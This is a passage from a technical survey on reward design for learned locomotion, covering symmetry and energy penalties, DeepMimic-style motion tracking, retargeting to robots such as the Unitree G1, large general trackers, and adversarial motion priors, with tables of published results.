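Adding the symmetry loss lowered torque in every case, so training with the energy penalty alone had not produced the lowest-energy gait. The symmetry loss also sped up training. Because it applies to actions in mirrored situations, it still allows an uneven gait when the situation is uneven. For example, a humanoid carrying a 10 kg object in its right hand moved its left side more vigorously to compensate.

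The same approach worked on a quadruped and a six-legged creature, for which motion recordings may not exist. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the movement was not as good as in animation methods that use recorded motion. The movement also depended on the strength of the simulated joints, and a humanoid with much stronger legs hopped. Symmetry terms are still used for humanoid robots. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model* (2024) applies a mirror loss to both the policy's actions and the network that estimates future reward.

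### Where low effort and human movement part

Human movement is a harder test, partly because people notice small errors in it. Yu and colleagues' humanoid swung its arms when it ran but hardly at all when it walked, whereas people swing theirs in both gaits. Some later projects have gone back to specifying such features in the reward. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) includes one reward term for keeping the supporting knee straight and others that encourage arm swing, even though the full reward also penalizes torque.

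A penalty on effort does not guide the training algorithm toward an efficient gait. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) draws on unpowered walking machines, which can walk down a gentle slope using only gravity. Early in training, the researchers tilted gravity by 5 degrees so that a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid was in effect walking downhill, and they added rewards that favored low-work stepping. They then removed the tilt and the added rewards and finished training under normal conditions. Depending on speed, the final policy had a cost of transport 6.8% to 15.2% lower than a policy trained without the slope phase. The lasting reward, including its effort penalty, was the same for both, so ordinary training had produced a less efficient gait than it could have. On the real robot the saving was only 4.5%,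 which is within the variation between trials, but it reached 16.3% when the researchers also used recorded human walking.

Choi and colleagues also explain why a robot that moves like a person may not be energy-efficient. Human tendons store and return energy, but the robot's motors have to do that work themselves, and its limbs differ in weight from a person's. The robot's most efficient gait may therefore not be its most human-looking one, and a designer who wants both will have to compromise. The two goals don't always conflict, since Escontrela and colleagues' quadruped used less energy when it learned from recorded dog motion.

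Models with simulated muscles remove most of the mismatch between bodies, but a gap between simulated and human gait remains. In *Closing the realism gap in physics-based gait simulations*, Gambietz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a human model with 92 leg muscles and searched for the best gait at a given speed. They tried minimizing metabolic energy, and also effort, measured by cubing each muscle's activation. They then added a prior, learned from about 58 hours of motion capture, that scores how likely a body state is in human gait. The table gives the difference between the simulated and measured joint angles.

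| What the model optimized | Walking at 1.2 m/s | Running at 3.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic energy | 22.1° | 35.3° |
| Muscle effort | 13.0° | 28.6° |
| Learned prior | 6.9° | 9.5° |
| Metabolic energy and learned prior | 4.9° | 10.5° |

Minimizing energy gave the worst joint angles of the four, but the energy term was still useful. With the learned prior alone, the errors in the forces on the ground were two to three times as large as with the prior and the energy term together. The prior supplied realistic poses, and the energy term helped make the forces realistic.

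It is unclear which quantity people minimize when they move. With the prior in place, metabolic energy explained walking and slow running better, while muscle effort explained fast running better. When Gambietz and colleagues left the walking speed unspecified, the model walked at 1.21 m/s, close to the speed at which people use the least energy per distance. People usually choose speeds between 1.2 and 1.5 m/s, so they often walk faster than they would if they minimized only energy.

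The model's clearest failures involved discomforts and risks that people feel but the objective left out. On simulated ground that absorbed no energy, it sometimes ran with stiff knees, very brief ground contact and high impact forces. This used about half the metabolic energy of its normal running, but people do not run that way, and the researchers suggest that pain or the risk of injury may be the reason. With weakened hip muscles, the model walked faster and placed its feet closer together, which patients do not do. Patients also have to consider pain, stability and the fear of falling. Each of these is a tacit expectation in the sense used earlier, and an energy penalty does not account for them any more than a speed reward does.

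Some recent work gets human-like movement without an energy term. *Lambda-Hold Control* (Lee, Lee and Ahn, 2026) trained a model with 90 muscles to sprint, using a reward for forward speed that shrinks if the body drifts sideways. The policy sets a threshold length for each muscle, and a simulated reflex activates the muscle when it stretches past that length. Because the skeleton links the muscles, those that work together tend to stretch and contract together. Within about an hour of training, the model could sprint at 4 m/s with a symmetric, alternating stride. When the policy controlled the muscles directly under the same reward, the model took a step or two and dived to the ground.

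Here, the constraint came from how the controller worked. The task probably helped too. Running as fast as possible leaves less room for wasteful movement than walking at 1 m/s, because most wasteful movements would slow the model down. Lee and colleagues chose sprinting partly because its goal is uncontroversial, whereas any reward for walking makes a debatable assumption about what people are trying to achieve. The model still matched human runners only partly. At 4.5 m/s, people bent the swinging knee to about 117 degrees, but the model bent it no further than the roughly 85 degrees it reached at lower speeds. The timing of its muscle activity had an average correlation of 0.42 with human recordings. The calf muscles matched well, but the main muscle at the front of the shin was active mostly at the wrong times.

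## Tracking recorded motion

Energy and symmetry terms leave many details of a movement unspecified, such as how far the arms swing or how much the knee bends. A recording of a person supplies all of these details, and motion tracking rewards the agent for matching the recording pose by pose.

Most later trackers follow the pattern of *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which used the same imitation reward to train a simulated humanoid to copy 24 skills, from walking to backflips. Each skill came from a clip about 0.5 to 5 seconds long.

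### Turning a clip into a reward

A clip is a list of poses, one for each moment. It doesn't include the forces that produced the motion, so the policy has to find motor commands that take the simulated body through the same poses. To stay in step with the clip, the policy also receives a number called the phase, which rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

The reward compares the character with the clip in four ways:

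imitation reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × center of mass

Each term runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks exponentially with the squared error.

| Term | Error | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Angle of each joint, in radians | exp(−2 × sum of squared errors) |
| Velocity | Turning speed of each joint, in radians per second | exp(−0.1 × sum of squared errors) |
| Hands and feet | Position of each, in meters | exp(−40 × sum of squared errors) |
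| Center of mass | Position, in meters | exp(−10 × squared error) |

If one foot is 10 cm from its place in the clip and everything else matches, the squared error is 0.01 m². The hands-and-feet term is then exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, and the whole reward falls from 1 to about 0.95. An error of about 11 degrees in a single joint lowers the reward by the same amount through the pose term. The constants therefore determine how much errors in foot placement count relative to errors in joint angles. Peng and colleagues chose them by hand and list this among the method's limitations.

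The exponential also affects how easily the agent can learn. A foot that is 2 cm off scores 0.98, so small errors hardly matter. At 30 cm the score is 0.03, and moving the foot further away barely lowers it. A policy that is far from the clip therefore gets little indication of how to improve.

### Where episodes start and end

In a backflip, for example, a character that starts every episode standing can reach the mid-air poses only by jumping well. Until it can also land, jumping earns less reward than staying on the ground, so it has no incentive to practice the jump.

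Peng and colleagues instead start each episode at a random moment in the clip, so the character sometimes begins upside down in mid-air and only has to learn the landing. They describe these starting states as "an additional channel" for information from the recording. Besides being scored by the reward on the poses it reaches, the agent starts in poses that it could not yet reach alone.

They also end an episode when a part such as the head or torso touches the ground, and the character gets no reward for the remaining time. Otherwise, much of the early training data would show the character struggling on the floor. The rule also adds a little information from the recording, that the performer stayed up. It has to suit the clip, since a rolling person's torso does touch the ground.

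The table gives the share of the maximum imitation reward that each policy earned with and without these two rules.

| Skill | Both rules | No starts within the clip | No ending at a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Walking needed neither rule, but for the other skills, a character trained without the fall rule could fall over and mime the motion on the ground.

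The backflip result is more worrying because the score barely reflected the failure. When no training episodes started partway through the clip, the character made a small backward hop while staying upright, and this earned 92% as much as the real backflip. Even a reward that compares every joint with a recording can therefore be underspecified in practice. Most of these figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues saw consistent behavior when they repeated some of the runs.

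### Removing the task or the clip

When a policy has a task as well as a motion to imitate, Peng and colleagues weight the imitation reward at 0.7 and the task reward at 0.3. They tested what each reward contributes on two tasks, hitting a nearby target with a spinning kick and throwing a ball at a target about three meters away with a baseball pitch. The task reward rises as the foot or ball gets closer to the target. The table shows how often each policy hit the target in 100 trials.

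| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick the target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw at the target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

The character trained only to imitate the recorded pitch performed it well but rarely hit the target. Training with only the task reward produced the highest hit rate, but the character ran toward the target with the ball. The task reward had no term for throwing. Adding the imitation reward ruled out this solution and reduced the success rate by 18 percentage points.

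For the kick, adding the clip raised the success rate from 55% to 99%. A spinning kick is an effective way to hit a target at that height, and the agent probably would not have found it by trial and error.

### Fitting the motion to another body

Robots rarely have the same proportions or joints as the person in the recording. Converting the motion to the new body is called retargeting, and the simplest method is to copy the joint angles. Peng and colleagues did this for a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with almost four times the mass of their original character. A policy trained on the copied running clip earned 0.846 of the maximum reward. The original character's running policy earned 0.013 on Atlas without retraining. The clip transferred much better because the new policy could learn the forces needed to move the heavier body.

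Copying a performer's joint angles to a robot can put its hands and feet in the wrong places. If the robot has shorter legs than the performer, the same leg swing covers less ground, so its feet have to slide if its trunk still travels as far as the performer's did. Retargeting can also push feet through the floor, pass one leg through the other or make a joint jump between frames.

The tracking reward counts these faults as part of the motion, so a policy earns reward for copying a sliding foot just as it does for copying the performer's arm swing. If a fault is physically impossible to copy, the policy can't earn the full reward, and it may lose its balance while trying.

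In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects training. They took 21 clips of walking, running, dancing and sports, and used four versions of each, converted to the Unitree G1 humanoid. Three versions came from open-source methods, including their own, GMR, and the robot's manufacturer released the fourth. They trained a separate policy on every version, without adjusting the reward to compensate for faults.

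For 14 of the clips, all four versions worked almost every time. Several of the failures had visible causes. One method pushed the robot into the floor in two long dances, by 60 cm in one case, and the resulting policies never completed either dance. Another made the legs pass through each other in a stop-and-go run, and the policy completed the run in 26% of trials in a second simulator. In GMR's version of a 68-second dance, the waist angle jumped repeatedly for about 10 seconds, and the success rate fell to 51%. With the manufacturer's version, policies completed all of these clips in every trial in the second simulator.

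Araújo and colleagues suspect that developers can hide most of these faults with enough work on the reward and on randomizing the simulator. That work would bring back some of the hand-tuning that recorded motion was supposed to replace.

A policy can also follow a poor conversion perfectly. Tracking error measures the distance to the retargeted clip, so it can be low even when that clip no longer looks like the performer. Araújo and colleagues therefore showed 20 people short videos and asked which conversion was closer to the original. People preferred GMR to the other two open-source methods. They rated the manufacturer's version as more faithful than GMR, but often found the two hard to tell apart.

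Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* that retargeting commits the robot to one fixed way of matching its body to the human's or dog's, which can hide nuances of the motion. Their policies take the raw human or dog motion as input, so the robot needs no retargeting once it is in use. During training, however, the reward still compares the robot with a retargeted version of the motion, so mistakes in that version can affect what the robot learns.

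### Trackers for long and varied recordings

Tracking has become more useful for real robots because it needs less tuning for each motion and because policies can now follow motions that were not in their training data.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used one reward and one set of training settings for motions ranging from balancing on one leg to sprinting. The reward has four equally weighted tracking terms, for the position, orientation, speed and turning speed of selected body parts. It has only three penalties, compared with a dozen in Escontrela and colleagues' hand-written list. These penalize reaching joint limits, abrupt changes in the commands and the robot hitting itself.

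Liao and colleagues also had to decide which parts of a recording matter. When pushed, a robot will drift from the performer's path. If its limbs had to match fixed positions in the room, it would have to distort its movement to catch up. Their method moves and turns the limb targets with the robot's trunk but keeps the heights from the clip, so the robot can preserve the style of the motion even in a different place.

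Their rules for starting and ending episodes use more of the recording than a simple fall rule does. An episode ends if the height or tilt of the trunk, or the height of a hand or foot, strays too far from the recording. New episodes start more often in the parts of the recording where the robot has been failing. Without this extra practice, policies for three long recordings still failed at a cartwheel, a jumping spin and a balancing move after 30,000 rounds of training. With it, they learned the full recordings in 8,000 to 10,000 rounds. A real G1 then performed two cartwheels in a row, a jump with a full turn, the Charleston and an elderly person's walk.

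Liao and colleagues trained a separate tracker for each recording. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on 611 hours of motion, using 128 graphics processors for a week. They tested it on kinds of motion absent from the training data, and counted a run as successful if the pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 cm of their heights in the clip. The largest model succeeded on 99.6% of these clips, with an average position error of 24 mm. A model about one thirty-fifth of its size succeeded on 98.0%, with an average error of 28 mm. On a real G1, the largest model completed 123 of 124 clips.

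A useful tracker no longer needs that much hardware. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, trained several versions of a tracker on 11,151 clips, each in about 25 hours on one consumer graphics card. Every version completed all 1,024 test clips in simulation without falling, though the tests did not include pushes. The versions differed in accuracy. For example, removing the policy's short memory of recent steps increased the errors by 10% to 50%.

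Much less data may also be enough. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) reports training a general tracker on about 3.5 hours of carefully selected motion, and argues that duplicate and poor-quality clips interfere with training. The two projects used different methods and tests, so their results do not settle how much data a tracker needs. Both removed motions that the robot could not perform. Luo and colleagues started with about 700 hours and discarded motions such as climbing stairs and sitting down. Removing them makes training easier but leaves the robot without a prior for those activities.

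Large trackers still need some hand-written terms. Luo and colleagues' reward has seven tracking terms with weights set by hand, and five penalties. One penalty discourages shaking of the head and wrists. The performers presumably did not tremble, but a reward for matching positions hardly discourages a small, rapid tremor, because it changes the position of a wrist very little.

Even so, a tracker can outperform a controller with a reward designed for one task. Luo and colleagues connected their tracker to a model that generates walking and running motions, then compared it in simulation with OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically to follow speed commands. At commanded speeds from 0 to 5 m/s, the robot stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs with the tracker and in 86 with OpenHomie. Much of the gap came from speeds above about 2 m/s, where OpenHomie's survival rate fell sharply.

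### Learning how to weigh the errors

Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, replaced the hand-set tracking weights with a discriminator. Its input is a list of the differences between the character and the clip in position, rotation and speed, rather than the movement itself.

Perfect tracking would make every number on the list zero. The discriminator learns to give a list of zeros a score of 1 and the agent's actual errors a score of 0. The agent's reward is:

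reward = −log(1 − score)

A score of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.7, and a score of 0.9 gives about 2.3, so the agent gains by making its errors harder to distinguish from zero. Once it has mastered the easy parts of a motion, the discriminator can detect only the remaining errors, so the reward depends more on reducing those. An additional penalty keeps the discriminator from reacting too sharply to small changes. Without it, the discriminator could reject everything except a perfect match, which would give the agent no guidance.

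The table compares this method with the DeepMimic reward. The errors are averages over five training runs.

| Clip | Position error, DeepMimic reward (m) | Position error, learned weighting (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Backflip | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Cartwheel | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Vault over boxes | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Sideflip | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Run | 0.013 | 0.165 |

Training with the DeepMimic reward failed on the backflip and cartwheel in about half the runs, which explains much of the difference on those clips. On the vault, characters trained with this reward tripped over the boxes and then ran in place.

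The learned weighting also had failures. In the sideflip, the character just stood on the ground. Zhang and colleagues had switched off the rule that ends an episode when the pose strays too far from the clip, and they note that earlier projects used such rules to prevent this. When running, the character copied the movement but did not keep up with the clip's position. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the position of the whole body is only three numbers in a long list, and the penalty on sharp reactions keeps the discriminator from giving them much more weight than the rest. People no longer set the weights directly, but they still affect the balance by choosing what goes on the list.

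Zhang and colleagues also tried the method without recorded motion, on a four-legged Unitree Go1 with 12 objectives from a hand-designed walking reward. The robot took longer strides, lifted its feet higher and shuffled less than it did with a policy trained on the original weighted sum, but it followed speed commands slightly less well. This suggests that poorly chosen weights, and not only missing terms, cause some of the unnatural movement that hand-written rewards produce.

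### When a clip constrains too much

Tracking is a good choice when someone has a recording of the right behavior and wants a close copy, as with a dance, a stunt or a robot that mirrors a remote operator. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, policies that learned only the general style of a clip usually strayed further from it than tracking policies did. In *MimicKit*, a guide to a software library for motion imitation, Peng (2025) recommends DeepMimic as a reliable starting point but warns that tracking often produces policies too inflexible to adapt the recorded behavior to new tasks.

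How closely the agent must follow a clip depends partly on the reward weights. Suppose a character has to lift one foot 20 cm higher than in the clip to clear a box. With the DeepMimic constants, the hands-and-feet term falls to 0.20, which lowers the total reward at that step by about 0.08 if the other terms stay the same. The task reward can add up to 0.3 per step, so departing from the clip can still increase the total. Peng and colleagues found that characters could adapt in this way. One learned to run over gaps and low walls from a single clip of running on flat ground, and another learned to follow a winding beam from a clip of walking straight. Atlas learned to climb stairs from a clip of level walking, but its gait was awkward, and the researchers suspect the clip was a poor match for stairs.

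The timing of a clip is harder to change. The phase in DeepMimic advances at a constant rate, so a character knocked off balance cannot take an extra moment to recover before continuing. Adding more clips helps only if they are similar. Peng and colleagues rewarded the character for matching whichever of five walking and turning clips fit best at each moment, and it switched between them sensibly. But when the clips were as different as a frontflip and a sideflip, the policy sometimes learned only some of them.

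Large trackers can avoid this problem by following a new motion for each situation. In Luo and colleagues' system, a separate model generates the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement from a requested speed, direction and style, and the tracker copies it. The available styles include happy, stealthy, injured and drunken walks. The tracker will copy any of them, so the person or program that supplies the motion must decide which movement is appropriate. The tracker's inputs describe only its own body and the motion to copy, so it would throw a requested punch the same way whether or not someone was standing within reach.

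## Learning a style reward from motion data

A tracking reward compares the agent with one recorded pose at a time, so a person or a program has to choose which clip to follow at each moment. This works for a dance, but it is awkward for a character that has to walk up to a target and punch it, because the right clip depends on the distance to the target, and there may be no recording of anyone doing both. Often it doesn't matter which clip the character copies, as long as it moves like the people in the recordings.

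In adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method Peng and colleagues published in 2021, a discriminator scores each short piece of the agent's movement by how closely it resembles the recordings as a whole, and the agent is rewarded for this resemblance. The clips don't need labels or a fixed order, and the agent doesn't have to keep time with them.

### How a discriminator supplies a reward

AMP adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. A simpler way to imitate an expert is to train a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. With few recordings, this tends to go wrong, because small errors lead the agent into situations the recordings don't cover, where its predictions are worse.

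GAIL learns a reward from the recordings instead. Its discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), the same formula as in the learned tracking reward described earlier. As the agent and discriminator train together, the discriminator learns to detect subtler differences between the agent's behavior and the expert's. Nobody has to list these differences in advance, which makes the approach attractive for expectations that people can't put into words.

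Because motion clips contain no actions, Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator transitions, meaning pairs of successive states, in place of states and actions. They also changed its training loss. A probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so when the agent's movement is easy to identify, as it is early in training, almost everything it does scores close to 0. The agent then gets little indication of which attempts were better. AMP's discriminator can output any number, and it trains toward a target of 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the agent's:

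loss = average over recorded transitions of (D − 1)² + average over the agent's transitions of (D + 1)² + 5 × average over recorded transitions of (gradient of D)²

The style reward is:

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²]

| Discriminator's score D | Calculation | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.25 × 0² | 1 |
| 0 | 1 − 0.25 × 1² | 0.75 |
| −1 | 1 − 0.25 × 2² | 0 |

It may seem odd that a score of 0, halfway between the two targets, earns three quarters of the maximum. But this is what a perfect imitation would earn. Suppose that a certain transition makes up a fraction a of the recordings and a fraction b of the agent's movement. Ignoring the gradient term, the loss is lowest when D = (a − b)/(a + b). Putting this into the reward formula gives:

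style reward = 1 − (b / (a + b))²

An agent that makes every movement exactly as often as the recordings do has a = b and earns 0.75 per step. A movement that never occurs in the recordings earns nothing, and one that occurs twice as often in the recordings as in the agent's behavior earns about 0.89. A real discriminator only approximates these values because it has to generalize from limited samples, but the formula implies that the agent gains by matching the whole mix of recorded movement, not only its most typical part.

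The last term in the loss is a gradient penalty, where the gradient is how steeply the score changes with small changes in the input. If the score is still rising at a recorded transition, the agent can gain by going past it, for example by swinging a leg further than any dog in the recordings did. The discriminator then learns to reject the exaggerated swing, the agent overcorrects, and training can oscillate. The penalty flattens the score around recorded movement. It mattered more than any other component Peng and colleagues tested. When they removed it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible faults.

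Each round of training has five steps:

1. The character attempts the task with its current policy, and the program stores each transition.
2. The discriminator scores the transitions, and the formula turns each score into a style reward.
3. The program adds the style reward to the task reward, with equal weights.
4. The discriminator trains on a batch of recorded transitions and a batch of the character's own.
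5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the combined reward.

The character's batch in the fourth step comes from a replay buffer, which holds transitions from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Without the earlier transitions, the discriminator could specialize in the character's most recent faults and let old ones return. As in motion tracking, AMP starts episodes at random moments in the clips and, on most tasks, ends them when the character falls. Training each policy took 100 to 300 million steps, or about 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

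### Changing only the recordings

The best evidence that the data can supply an unstated expectation comes from the experiment mentioned at the start, in which Peng and colleagues trained a simulated human on one task with different clips. The task reward for moving in a given direction was:

task reward = exp(−0.25 × (target speed − speed in the target direction)²)

A character moving at 1.5 m/s when the target is 5 m/s receives a reward of about 0.05 per step. The reward function has no term for gait, posture or arm swing. The returns below are fractions of the maximum task return, averaged over three training runs.

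| Recordings | Total length | Target speed | Task return | What the character learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.90 | Changes gait with speed |
| Running only | 204 s | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.63 | Runs, and is too fast at low targets |
| Walking only | 230 s | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.46 | Walks, and is too slow at high targets |
| Stealthy walking | 137 s | 1 m/s | 0.89 | Creeps |
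| Zombie walking | 18 s | 1 m/s | 0.94 | Shambles |

The stealthy and zombie runs had the easier fixed speed, so only the first three returns are comparable. Those three runs differed only in the recordings. With the mixed collection, the character walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran at about 4.5 m/s. It also leaned into turns and slowed down before sharp changes of direction. The characters trained on walking or running did not change gait, which suggests that the task reward alone did not cause the changes.

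The clips don't need to show the task. For the walk-and-punch task, the collection had separate clips of walking and punching, but none that combined them. The character learned to walk to the target and punch it when it came within range. After the researchers added clips of people getting up from the ground, the character learned to recover from falls. When it fell forward, it tucked into a roll so that it could stand up sooner, a behavior none of the clips showed.

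A style can still get in the way of a task. The zombie clips reduced the return for dribbling a soccer ball from 0.78 to 0.60, and for reaching a location from 0.63 to 0.50. Gaps in the recordings can also act as unintended constraints. Choi and colleagues used a prior learned from 127 clips of walking to train a humanoid robot to move in all directions. The robot was poor at following commands to step sideways and used a lot of energy doing so, which the researchers suspect was due to the lack of sideways and backward walking in the clips.

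### Accuracy on a single clip

Peng and colleagues also tested how closely AMP could copy a single clip with no task reward, and compared it with the earlier DeepMimic tracking method. AMP doesn't synchronize the character with the clip, so the character may perform a motion correctly but faster or slower than the performer. They therefore aligned the two motions in time before measuring the average distance between matching joints. The table gives seven of their 20 comparisons.

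| Clip | Tracking error (m) | AMP error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Cartwheel | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Backflip | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Front flip | 0.278 | 0.425 |
| Side flip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Spin | 0.063 | 0.047 |

Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of the 20 clips, while AMP was more accurate on the humanoid's spin and side flip. Tracking policies also generally learned faster. For most everyday movements, AMP's extra error was a few centimeters or less, which is probably acceptable when the aim is to match a general style.

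AMP failed to reproduce the front flip. Its character shuffled forward instead, which kept it from falling over. Motion-tracking methods address this by ending an episode when the pose strays too far from the clip, but AMP can't do that because it never assigns the character a particular pose to match. Not having to synchronize the character with a clip also lets AMP learn from a large, unsorted collection of motions.

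### Mode collapse

A policy trained with AMP may copy a few of the recorded behaviors and ignore the rest, including some that would suit the task better. Researchers call this mode collapse. The 2025 review *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* describes the policy settling on a narrow set of movements that reliably fool the discriminator.

The formula above favors matching the whole mix of recorded motions, but trial and error may not get the policy that far. Suppose half the recordings show a trot and half show a canter, and the policy only trots. With an ideal discriminator, it earns 1 − (2/3)², or about 0.56 per step, while a policy that did both equally would earn 0.75. A convincing canter would earn nearly 1 at first, because the policy has not produced any. But its early attempts at a canter are likely to resemble neither gait and earn little.

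Many later projects reduce the problem by dividing up the recordings. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) gives the discriminator a code for the requested skill, such as walking or jumping, so a movement has to match that skill as well as look real. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people dodging to train four discriminators, one each for dodges to the left, right, front and back. The program picks the one that matches the direction the robot needs to escape. *T-GMP* gives the discriminator a map of the ground, so that styles meant for different terrain don't merge into one.

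These remedies bring back some of the sorting that AMP was designed to avoid. Someone has to decide that a dodge to the left is a different behavior from a dodge to the right, and collapse can still happen within each group. Training is also still not entirely dependable. *HuMBLE* (2026) cites unstable training and indirect control over behavior as drawbacks of adversarial methods, and uses a different method to train a humanoid from human recordings.

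### A robot trained on 4.5 seconds of dog motion

Escontrela and colleagues applied AMP, first used in animation, to a real robot, the Unitree A1. They used 4.5 seconds of German Shepherd clips showing pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, which is only about 135 transitions at the policy's rate of 30 steps per second. They retargeted the clips to the robot's body and calculated its speeds from the differences between frames. The policy trained for four billion steps, equivalent to about 4.2 years of movement, which took 16 hours on one graphics card.

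In simulation, they compared the task reward alone, the task reward with AMP, and the task reward with the long list of penalties described earlier. They calculated cost of transport from the power the motors deliver to the joints, leaving out braking.

| Target speed (m/s) | Speed, AMP | Speed, penalty list | Speed, task only | Cost of transport, AMP | Cost of transport, penalty list | Cost of transport, task only |
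|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The robot trained with AMP had a cost of transport 21% to 32% lower than the one trained with the penalty list. Both followed speed commands slightly less well than the robot trained on the task alone, missing the target by an average of 0.06 m/s compared with 0.02 m/s. The AMP robot went too slowly, while the penalty-list robot went too fast.

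For this robot, a style reward learned from a few seconds of dog motion could replace 13 hand-written terms, and the resulting policy used less energy. The AMP policy also worked on the real robot, including on a course with sharp turns, although the clips did not show a dog moving at the commanded speeds. When the command rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot changed from a pace to a canter, in which all four feet leave the ground for part of each stride. Neither the penalty list nor the task reward includes a term for changing gait.

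### Whether the data carry a dog's efficiency

Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy used little energy because it copied a dog's motion. Dogs have evolved efficient ways of moving, so the policy may have picked up some of that efficiency without an energy term in its reward. Changing gait with speed, as animals do, would save more energy.

Fu and colleagues, working with the same model of robot, had warned the year before that copying reference motions can give a robot a realistic but inefficient gait. Movement that suits a human's or an animal's body may not suit the robot's motors. An energy penalty lets the robot find gaits that dogs don't use.

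The A1 results don't settle the disagreement, because the hand-written list penalizes torque but not power. The policy trained with AMP used less energy than the one trained with that list, but a policy trained with a good energy penalty might have used even less. Escontrela and colleagues' project page has a video of an "informal race" between their robot and one running Fu and colleagues' policy, but a race doesn't measure efficiency. Comparing the published energy figures doesn't help either, because Fu and colleagues subtract the power of braking motors and Escontrela and colleagues ignore it.

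The low energy use may instead come from the smooth movement in the clips, since any prior that discourages shaking and hopping will save energy, whether or not the animal was efficient. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) found a lower cost of transport when a quadruped learned from animal motion, and suggests that the motion prior may have helped by avoiding the jumping gaits of the comparison policy. It adds that the approach still needs testing against explicit energy penalties. Escontrela and colleagues mention that animations can also train the discriminator. Evolution did not shape animations directly, so one way to separate the two explanations would be to compare the energy use of robots trained on animated and recorded dogs. Escontrela and colleagues don't report such a test.

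Results from other robots are mixed. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, retargeted 4.5 seconds of motion from the same dog recordings to Husky v.2, a quadruped with a propeller at each knee. In simulation on flat ground, the ranking reversed:

| Speed | Cost of transport, AMP | Cost of transport, penalty list |
|---|---|---|
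| 1 m/s | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| 2 m/s | 1.06 | 0.83 |

Wang and colleagues argue that AMP copies an animal's visible gait but not how its body gives way to absorb the impact when a foot lands. They added a reward for leg positions that let the joints soften impacts. This lowered AMP's cost of transport at 1 m/s to 1.33, still above the penalty list's 1.08. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty-list policy received the trunk's speed as an input and the AMP policy did not. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a dog's efficiency will transfer to any four-legged robot.

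On a humanoid, AMP saved energy but made the robot follow speed commands less accurately. Choi and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for a reward that already included a penalty on effort. In simulated forward walking at equal actual speeds, adding AMP lowered the cost of transport by about 12%, from 0.564 to 0.498. But the average error in following speed commands rose from 0.110 to 0.256 m/s, and the share of episodes in which the robot failed to make progress rose from almost none to about 16%. The researchers attribute both problems to the robot's slower acceleration. This result varied a lot among the three training runs. Still, the prior seems to have added something the effort penalty had not, since the robot also stood straighter and swung its arms more naturally.

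These experiments suggest that a robot trained with recorded motion often uses less energy than one trained with a reward that permits wasteful movement. They give little evidence that the robot inherits the animal's efficiency. A designer who cares about battery life should probably measure energy use on the robot and keep an energy term available for the reward.

### Choosing the discriminator's inputs

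A discriminator can enforce an expectation only if its inputs contain some evidence of whether the agent meets it. In AMP, the inputs describe the body at two successive moments: the speed and turning rate of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. Peng and colleagues measure all of these relative to the character and include nothing about the task.

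When the discriminator wasn't given speeds, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground sometimes learned to hold a fixed pose instead. The discriminator could in principle infer the speeds from the two poses it compares, but poses a thirtieth of a second apart differ very little, and in practice this was not enough. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives its discriminator five successive states instead of two, which provides more information about the movement.

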